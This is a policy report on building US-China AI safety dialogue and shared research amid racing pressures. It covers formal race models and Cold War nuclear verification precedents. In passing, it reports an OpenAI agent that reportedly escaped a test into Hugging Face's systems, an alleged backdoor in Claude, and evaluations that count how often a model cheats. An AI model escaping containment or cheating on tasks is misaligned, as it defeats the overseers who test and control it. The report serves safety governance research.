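# Building AI safety dialogue and shared research between rivals before the race intensifies

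## The question, the parties and the terms

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each wants to be ahead. Both face dangers that neither can handle alone. An AI system may malfunction and do damage abroad, a criminal group may use one as a weapon, or one side's mistake may look to the other like an attack. AI safety is the study of how to prevent such harm, largely by testing systems, monitoring their behavior and finding ways to keep them under human control.

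Competition gets in the way of that work. "Racing dynamics" means the pressure on competitors to spend less time or effort on safety because a rival may get ahead. A company that planned eight weeks of testing before a release has a reason to stop at five if it hears that a competitor will launch then, even if its managers know that the other three weeks matter. Rivals might ease some of that pressure, or limit the harm it does, by talking to each other and studying the dangers together. The question is whether the two countries and their companies can set up such talks and joint research before competition makes this even harder.

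### The parties

Only the two governments can commit their countries to anything. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the AI talks for Washington, and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, leads them for Beijing, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. China's commerce ministry described their first AI dialogue, in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. So the officials who negotiate tariffs also negotiate on AI. That encourages linkage, or making cooperation on one subject depend on concessions in another, such as chip exports.

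Official texts give these talks two names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the same agreement, uses "artificial intelligence".

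The companies own the models and employ many of the people who understand them. In the United States the main ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; in China they include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a national crisis. Xiao sees some convergence among company leaders, since Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek have both recently spoken in public about preparing for much more powerful AI. Public statements are easy to make, though, and Xiao also reports that Alibaba barred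 its staff from using Anthropic's model Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor, a hidden way into the software.

Government AI safety institutes narrow the gap between people who understand the technology and people with the authority to act, because they employ technical staff and answer to ministers. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing research bodies rather than a single agency.

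Finally, independent scientists can meet when governments will not. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Those counts leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they miss the recent years of rivalry. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers have increasingly limited chances to deal with each other directly.

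### Why rivals might share an interest

States that distrust each other still cooperate when a danger is too large for any one of them to manage alone, or when uncertainty about the other side is itself dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues take both reasons from the study of international relations and think they probably apply to AI.

Accidents that cross borders are the clearest case. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai helped contain it. Anyone can download and run an open model, so the defenders could use Chinese technology without anyone in China agreeing to help. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than Xiao takes it to be of how much international cooperation matters when AI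 fails.

Misuse by non-state groups threatens both governments too. Neither gains if a gang uses an AI model to shut down hospitals, or if a terrorist group uses one to work on a pathogen. Xiao sees this as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. The shared interest is limited, however, because both governments want strong cyber tools for themselves. An agreement on criminal misuse would not settle what the two states may do to each other.

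One side can also misread an accident as an attack. A faulty warning system, or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake, may look deliberate to the government affected. That government has little time and few facts when deciding how to respond, and retaliating would turn the accident into a conflict.

Something close to this apparently happened in 2026. CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that American forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an AI error. The Straits Times carried the story as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the sequence of events. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified parts for nuclear weapons in the cargo. The analyst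 missed the error, used AI again to format the text as a normal report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely and halted the operation.

The account comes from unnamed sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If it is right, an AI mistake can pass through much of a military before anyone notices. But Americans caught this one by checking their own paperwork. A line to Beijing would have mattered only if the boarding had gone ahead and the US had needed to explain quickly and believably that it was acting on a mistake.

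Rivals can share an interest in preventing accidents while disagreeing about how fast to develop AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, senior Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development but looked favourably on safety cooperation with the United States, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports need not hold back new technology. People who hold that view will reject a slowdown but may still agree to share accident reports.

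### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but no longer is.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might measure ability by giving a model a copy of a company network with a known flaw and recording how often it breaks in without help. They might measure tendency by giving the model an easy chance to cheat on a task and counting how often it does.

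Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, as when Bessent met He in September. Track 2 talks are between private experts only, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. An example could be a workshop where a company's head of testing explains a failed safeguard to civil servants from both capitals, who are there to listen and have no power to sign anything.

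Bucknall and colleagues define coordination, collaboration and cooperation clearly enough to use here, though they concede that scholars disagree about what the terms mean. Coordination means that parties pursue agreed aims separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without setting up any joint work. Collaboration means that parties do the work jointly, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested a model. Cooperation covers both coordination and collaboration.

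The distinction helps clarify what a government means when it announces "cooperation". Two governments that each promise to test frontier models have coordinated, but neither has learned anything about how the other tests. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange would go further than parallel promises but fall short of joint testing.

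### Talks and research as separate problems

Can rivals build talks that last? And can they build shared research? People often run these together, and they are different problems.

Talks need a dialogue mechanism, which is a standing arrangement with named participants, a schedule and an agenda. An incident channel is a narrower arrangement for one government to tell another about a serious AI accident or misuse. Both depend mainly on political permission, which two leaders can grant or withdraw in an afternoon.

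Shared research needs shared safety research infrastructure, meaning the tests, software, computing facilities, data and procedures that several parties use to study AI safety. It may include tools for verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware without relying on trust. Besides permission, this research requires somebody to grant access to models, machines or methods, and that access carries risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could expose secrets or help a rival catch up, and that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

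They also describe how safety work can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, which is called capability spillover in this report. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make a model safer and also improve its performance. An official worried about national security may therefore, without contradiction, support talks about AI accidents and oppose a joint laboratory.

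Dialogue and shared research can each succeed without the other. American and Chinese scientists published together for years while their governments barely discussed AI. Ministers could just as easily meet every quarter while laboratories share no tests.

### Announced, operating, tested

Governments announce many arrangements that nobody uses, so it helps to grade how real each one is. An arrangement is announced when it exists on paper, operating when people use it routinely, and tested when it has worked through a political crisis.

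In an invented example, two rival countries, Arland and Belmark, sign a communiqué in March that creates a desk for warning each other of AI accidents. Newspapers print the desk's name, but nobody works there yet, so it is only announced. By September each side has appointed two duty officers, who speak every Monday. The desk is operating in October, when Belmark's officer reports a fault in a model that banks in both countries use, and Arland's banks switch the model off.

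The following spring, Arland shuts Belmark's chip makers out of its market, and Belmark recalls its ambassador. The desk faces its first test that same week, when an AI agent from an Arland company gets loose by mistake and stops the cranes at Belmark's largest port. Arland's officer calls within the hour, Belmark's officer answers, and Belmark's cabinet holds off retaliating while engineers check the explanation. If Belmark's ministers had forbidden their officer to answer, the desk would again have existed in name only, however well the Monday calls had gone.

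An arrangement can earn the top grade only after a crisis has tested it. A drill can show that the phones work, but it reveals little about whether an angry minister will let anyone answer them. A well-designed arrangement may therefore stay at "operating" for years just because no crisis has come.

Some claims fall below even the lowest grade. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed, at a meeting in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control. That is a general aim and does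 not mention a military agreement.

By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. They had held one round of the dialogue in September, and UDN reported that the next was set for 27 November. The channel had only been announced, with no public sign that it had been used, and Berkowitz noted in September that it had no clear rule on which incidents would count.

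### What "before" means

Racing is a matter of degree and has already begun, so there is no single starting point that dialogue must come before. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that even the friendly Shenzhen meeting took place amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

"Before the race intensifies" means before each further step in the race. In the earlier example, a company cut its testing from eight weeks to five. Its competitor may respond by cutting to four, which would give the company a reason to go to three. An agreement made after the first cut cannot bring back the lost weeks, but it may keep both companies from cutting further. Governments also move in steps, such as a new round of chip controls or a decision to hand a military task to an AI system.

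On this reading, "is it too late?" has no single answer. An incident channel that opens after one accident may be in time for the next. Delay still matters, because a step taken in the meantime can make the next arrangement harder to build. Xiao fears that the current exchange of restrictions could undermine the dialogue that both governments want, and suggests avoiding new sanctions just before a round of talks.

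The steps also differ in size. AI systems may eventually do much of the work of designing their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. One step could then open a lead, or cause a loss of control, that no later agreement would undo. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong forum, said that this process had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber, though Xue did not conclude that development should slow. If Xue is right that it has begun, a great deal depends on build time, the time from the decision to create an arrangement to its first real use, because an arrangement that takes three years to build can't help with a step that comes in one year.

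## Deciding what talks and shared research should change about a race

Talks or joint research can start early enough and still not change the race. Their designers need to know why competitors cut safety and which of those causes the talks or research will address. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of why competitors cut safety. The models are too crude to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they make the possible causes explicit, and some of their results are counterintuitive.

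### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. It avoids disaster with probability s, so a winner with s = 0.25 has a 75% chance of causing one.

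A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team dislikes the other winning. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by some amount (the lead) and picks a safety level s. The follower can do one of two things:

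- It can hold back. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower.
- It can overtake. For that it must set its own safety just below s − lead, so it wins and succeeds with a probability of almost s − lead.

The follower holds back as long as

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − lead

which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

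s = lead / enmity, or 1 if the result is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a shorter argument. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derived it as a special case of a more general model. They found that the follower chooses a safety level (1 − e) times the leader's. When the leader is below complete safety, this choice brings the follower level with the leader in the race, so the leader would lose by adding any further precaution.

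If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. If talks bring enmity down to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2, safety reaches 1 and the risk falls to zero.

The first reductions in enmity improve safety the least. Lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.6 raises safety from 0.25 to only 0.33, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles safety from 0.5 to 1. If the model is roughly right, people who judge a dialogue by its early results may give up on it too soon.

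### Lowering enmity, or the price of safety

Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But enmity in the model is different from bad feeling. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it can come from an existing rivalry between states or from a technology so powerful that losing would endanger the loser. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would do them little harm.

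Friendly summits may ease existing rivalry, but they do much less to reduce the danger of losing. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate it has good reason to fear defeat, even if the two leaders get on well. Talks that aim to lower enmity therefore have to cover what a winner would do with its advantage. One proposal is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share very large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses this proposal using the Armstrong model.

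Shared research can reduce the performance that a team gives up for each unit of safety, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the safety tax. As an illustration, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, suppose that joint research halves this tax for both teams. A team's score is now its capability minus half its safety level. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own below s − 2 × lead to overtake, so the leader can raise its safety to 2 × lead / e, where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's limit is 0.5. Halving the safety tax raises this limit as much as halving enmity would, and it doesn't require the teams to become less hostile to each other.

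The gain is easily lost. In the same calculation, if the follower also learns enough from the joint work to cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls back to 0.25. Capability spillover that helps both teams equally does no harm in this model, because the lead stays the same. Whoever approves a joint programme should therefore ask whether it will help the follower catch up, as well as what it will make safer.

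### Safety gains that competitors spend on speed

That illustration is somewhat optimistic because the leader gives up 0.25 points of capability both before and after the research, so the whole gain goes into safety. Competitors may instead use a safety gain to go faster. Taking more risk once an activity becomes safer is called risk compensation, and some drivers may do it when they wear seat belts.

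A second example shows how this could cancel the benefit entirely. Suppose that joint research adds 5 percentage points to each team's safety without slowing it down, while a team's own precautions still slow it as much as before. Each team can then cut its own precautions by 5 points and move faster while staying as safe as it was. The leader's own precautions fall from 0.25 to 0.20 and the follower's from 0.05 to zero. Because the lead and the enmity have not changed, the leader's total safety is still 0.25.

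If the free gain is 10 points, the follower has only 5 points of precautions to drop. Once it has dropped them, it can't go any faster, and the leader's total safety rises to 0.30.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern in a fuller model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. In its example, researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company and government. Some years later, the systems companies deploy are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something more powerful. A safety gain does reduce the risk when a company is already at its "performance boundary", where making its systems more powerful would cost too much.

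Shared research helps most when competitors are reckless, and small advances may do nothing when competitors are fairly careful. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice because it needs restrictive assumptions.

The company in the earlier example planned eight weeks of testing. If a joint set of tests lets it find the same faults in three weeks, it could still test for eight and find more faults, or stop after three and release sooner. The tests alone don't determine which option it chooses, but an agreement on minimum testing might, and that is a good reason to negotiate one alongside the research.

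### The leader or the follower

Later work makes the case for protecting the lead, for example with chip controls, much less clear than the two-team formula suggests. In that formula, a longer lead always makes the leader safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they know how to reduce its risks. When the rivalry is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter rivals, however, a wider gap between leader and follower raises the risk, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report from an earlier version of the same work. A desperate follower may cut corners because it has no other chance.

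*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory game where players could choose unsafe development to gain speed. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A ministry or a company board may act differently from individuals in a game, but the result counts against relying on one side's dominance to keep everyone safe.

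A deal could give the follower a better option than gambling. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. But when the prize for being first is high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Negotiators would have to know roughly how large the gap is, and finding out carries a risk.

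### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

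A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's is reluctant to give up much safety for a little speed. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, strong teams also cut precautions whenever they see a rival close behind.

Having no information is always safest in the model, but a laboratory that tests its own AI systems cannot go back to that state. That leaves private or public information, and either can be the safer of the two. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, cutting corners matters more than skill, and the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

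Much of this result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped that assumption and added "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When luck plays a large part, teams gain little by cutting corners, and publishing capabilities makes the race safer. Public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness was high. In one set of simulations, it became riskier once decisiveness was high enough that a team scoring 0.2 above its rival would win about 77% of the time.

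Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. If so, rivals can compare capabilities more safely early in a race than near its end, which favours starting such exchanges soon. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the danger if it is not well founded, because rivals who think a small lead will decide the race have more reason to cut corners.

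Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned in 1961 that this was wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But even after learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. They also cite Sputnik, the first satellite, as a case of public information making things worse, because its launch in 1957 led Washington to hurry its own delayed programme. Both cases are mainly about how fast states built things and provide little evidence about the precautions they dropped.

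### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once. Real competitors watch each other for years and can respond to a rival's cut in safety by cutting their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, choosing any level from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

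The firms can race, always going at full speed, or pace, keeping to the speed of safety knowledge. What they do depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens racing firms, compares with two cutoffs:

- lower cutoff: (1 − g) × (α − β)
- upper cutoff: (1 − g) × α

Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is stable but lasting pacing is not. When it is above 1, only pacing is stable. Between the cutoffs, firms that expect pacing will pace and firms that expect racing will race, although both would be better off pacing.

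Neither firm can get out of a race in this middle range by slowing down alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. Talks could do most in this range, because the two sides only have to change what they expect of each other.

Below the lower cutoff, talks about intentions won't be enough, and something else has to change. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.5, and racing is no longer stable. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead, racing can persist no matter how fast safety research goes. A greater hazard also favours pacing, so joint research that uncovers a serious danger might change behaviour even before anyone knows how to fix it.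 This last point is an inference, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms already know the hazard.

They also take the speed of safety research as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players, makes the same assumption and lists it among its limits. So neither model covers the decision to pay for safety research together.

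Openness looks much better once rivals can respond. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development to safety knowledge gains an advantage until its rival notices. If that pace is half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months will be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival finds out. In the middle range, a long enough delay in detection can make pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside testers who track unreleased models from inside a company, and give the testing organisation METR as an example.

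The two results about information are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are, and have no later round in which to use what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping a promise. An evaluator could provide the second kind without revealing much of the first by confirming that a laboratory has stayed within agreed limits and keeping its scores private.

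Monitoring can still go wrong if the two sides only partly trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that choose when to stop for good, each unsure whether the other is a kind that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes, while with high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. At a middling level of trust, either outcome is possible, and making detection somewhat faster can make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop can wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops early. Very fast detection makes early stopping possible again. A half-built monitoring system could therefore do harm, so its builders should work on trust at the same time.

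### Matching arrangements to causes

A deal between two governments also leaves many companies competing. Adding teams raised the danger in most versions of the Armstrong model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They think commitment devices, which make a promise hard to break, can help in some circumstances.

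Some of the pressure to hurry does not come from rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for future rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Talks between rivals can address the last two, but a company with no competitors could still be impatient.

These models also leave out the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Preventing that mistake is the main reason to build an incident channel, so the case for one doesn't depend on whether it slows the race. The backfires in the table are possibilities to design against, and some are inferred from the models rather than shown in them.

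| Arrangement | What it acts on | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks | Enmity, and what each side expects the other to do | One side slows down while the other keeps racing behind the talks |
| Incident channel | The chance that a government misreads an accident; both sides' view of the hazard | A report reveals how capable a rival's system is, and the other side speeds up |
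| Meetings of independent scientists | Trust, and both sides' view of the hazard | Participants pass on methods that shorten the lead, or spread hype about a decisive race |
| Joint testing | Knowledge of each other's capabilities; the cost of testing | Scores show that the race is close, and both sides cut precautions |
| Shared safety research | The performance cost of safety; the speed of safety progress | Companies spend the gain on speed, or the follower catches up |
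| Verification and embedded evaluators | The delay before a rival notices a broken promise | With middling trust, each side waits for the other to stop first |
| Technology in return for restraint | The follower's reason to gamble | The gap is the wrong size, and the follower takes the technology and races anyway |
| Sharing the winner's benefits | Enmity | One side relies on the promise and holds back, and the winner breaks it |
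| Agreed minimum testing | The safety level itself | Companies outside the agreement gain by testing less |

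## Learning from rivals who cooperated on nuclear safety and test verification

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared to destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Each still wanted the other's weapons under firm control, because a bomb detonated by accident or by a rogue officer could start a war neither government had chosen. They also argued for decades about limits on nuclear tests, since neither trusted the other to keep a promise it couldn't check.

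Their officials and scientists therefore faced two problems that also appear in the models of AI racing, and they sometimes solved them. They had to make a rival safer without helping it get ahead, and show that they were keeping their word without revealing secrets.

### Telling the Soviets about nuclear locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters a code that senior commanders control, so a thief or a mutinous crew holding the weapon could not set it off.

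The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s. An unlocked Soviet bomb endangered Americans, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, so Washington gained some safety and gave up little. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as a precedent for making Chinese AI safer, but warns that such help could also make it more capable. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead.

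Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans passed on "basic designs", while Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied the case in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), describes a general concept. A rival could learn from the concept that a coded lock inside a weapon is possible and worth having. A design would also show how the lock works, which might help a saboteur defeat an American one, so Ding's account fits better with Washington's interest in protecting its own weapons.

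A country can explain a concept to a rival in one conversation, but it can't easily tell whether or how the rival uses it. American inspectors could not open Soviet weapons to look for locks. Soviet leaders also had their own strong reasons to keep control of their arsenal, so it is hard to say how much the American information influenced them.

Ding compares cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that he explains the outcomes by complexity and trust. Complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation, which takes a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Close cooperation is necessary partly because some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing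 a job and cannot fully write it down. For example, an engineer can easily explain what a lock is for, but learns which part will fail after ten years in a damp bunker by opening many old locks.

### Preparing to monitor a ban that did not exist

A ban on nuclear tests makes it harder to develop new weapons, but governments will accept one only if they expect to catch cheats. Underground tests are the hardest to detect because earthquakes and mining blasts also shake the ground. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban, and they proposed a worldwide network of stations.

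The treaty that governments signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal, partly because governments doubted that seismology was good enough to monitor them. Over the next 30 years, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor these tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963, but a treaty banning all tests came only in 1996.

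For the last 20 of those years, a technical group worked on the monitoring system without knowing whether there would be a treaty to monitor. Sweden proposed international cooperation on monitoring in March 1976, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). A later Conference on Disarmament report lists 32 countries whose experts had told the group about their national work, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

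The group studied how countries could pool their seismic data, which it sorted into two levels. Level I consists of parameters, the figures an analyst reads off a recording, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Level II consists of waveforms, the recordings themselves. An American who receives only Level I data from a Soviet station has to accept the Soviet analyst's reading, but can redo it with the Level II data. Both levels reveal little about how a bomb is built, so members could exchange them and still keep their weapon designs secret.

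The group then tested its methods in worldwide trials. In 1987 it agreed on a second trial, in which countries would exchange and analyse data at both levels. The third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. The treaty's monitoring system also detects radioactive material, sound waves in the air and sound waves in the sea, but Ringdal (1996) judged seismology the most developed of the four methods and gave the group much of the credit. Some of the group's people also went on to work on the treaty. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish defence researcher, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996 and then led the treaty organisation's work on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Institute.

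The group kept working when relations were bad, and when governments finally wanted a ban, diplomats had a monitoring method that many countries had already used together. Twenty years is far too slow for anyone worried about next year's AI models, but the group did not delay the treaty.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The quickest of these projects started outside government. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit and argued that nobody could verify a complete ban. In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and asked Ronald Reagan to do the same, but Reagan refused.

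The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group founded by lawyers, then signed its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The two organisations planned three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC had no seismologists, so it recruited them from universities and estimated its first-year costs at $2.4 million, according to the *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

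The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986) reported that an American team left for Kazakhstan on 8 July. Within a week, about six weeks after the signing, the team had set up the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) tell the story from the Soviet side in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*. The Soviets gave the Americans maps, geological data and a choice of locations near the Semipalatinsk test site, but kept them off the site itself. In November 1986, the State Department refused to let the Soviet seismologists enter Nevada. NRDC reported that the administration would admit them only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring device that the United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept. The Soviets declined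 and chose their sites from American descriptions. The stations around the Nevada test site started work only in early 1988, about 20 months after the agreement.

The teams replaced their first portable instruments with sensitive seismometers, placing one at each station at the bottom of a hole about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Staff in Kazakhstan carried magnetic tapes to a data centre, while a satellite link sent readings from the stations in the United States to San Diego. The Soviet institute found that the American equipment was more advanced and had to upgrade its own recording system in a hurry. Its engineers then took that system to Deep Springs in California and installed it beside the American one, so both sides could record the same tremor on their own machines.

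To test the network, the scientists fired chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. Two minutes before one planned blast in Kazakhstan, the recorder began to move, and many people there thought the charge had gone off early. Holly Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, probably in the western Pacific. The blast went off on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

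With three stations 200 to 300 kilometres away, the scientists could detect an explosion of about 10 tonnes, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit. Soviet researchers could locate explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres. But seismologists who took part later told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of this. The Soviet military could already measure Nevada tests above 1 kiloton to within about 20%. The project added a public demonstration, which made it harder for officials to pick whichever expert suited them and claim the question was still open.

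Secrecy had made such a demonstration more necessary. Before Western journals reached Soviet libraries, Soviet censors cut out articles about the alleged treaty violations, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and NRDC said its project had helped bring this about. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law, and testing continued. Technical success and support in Congress were not enough to change government policy.

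### Measuring a bomb in two ways

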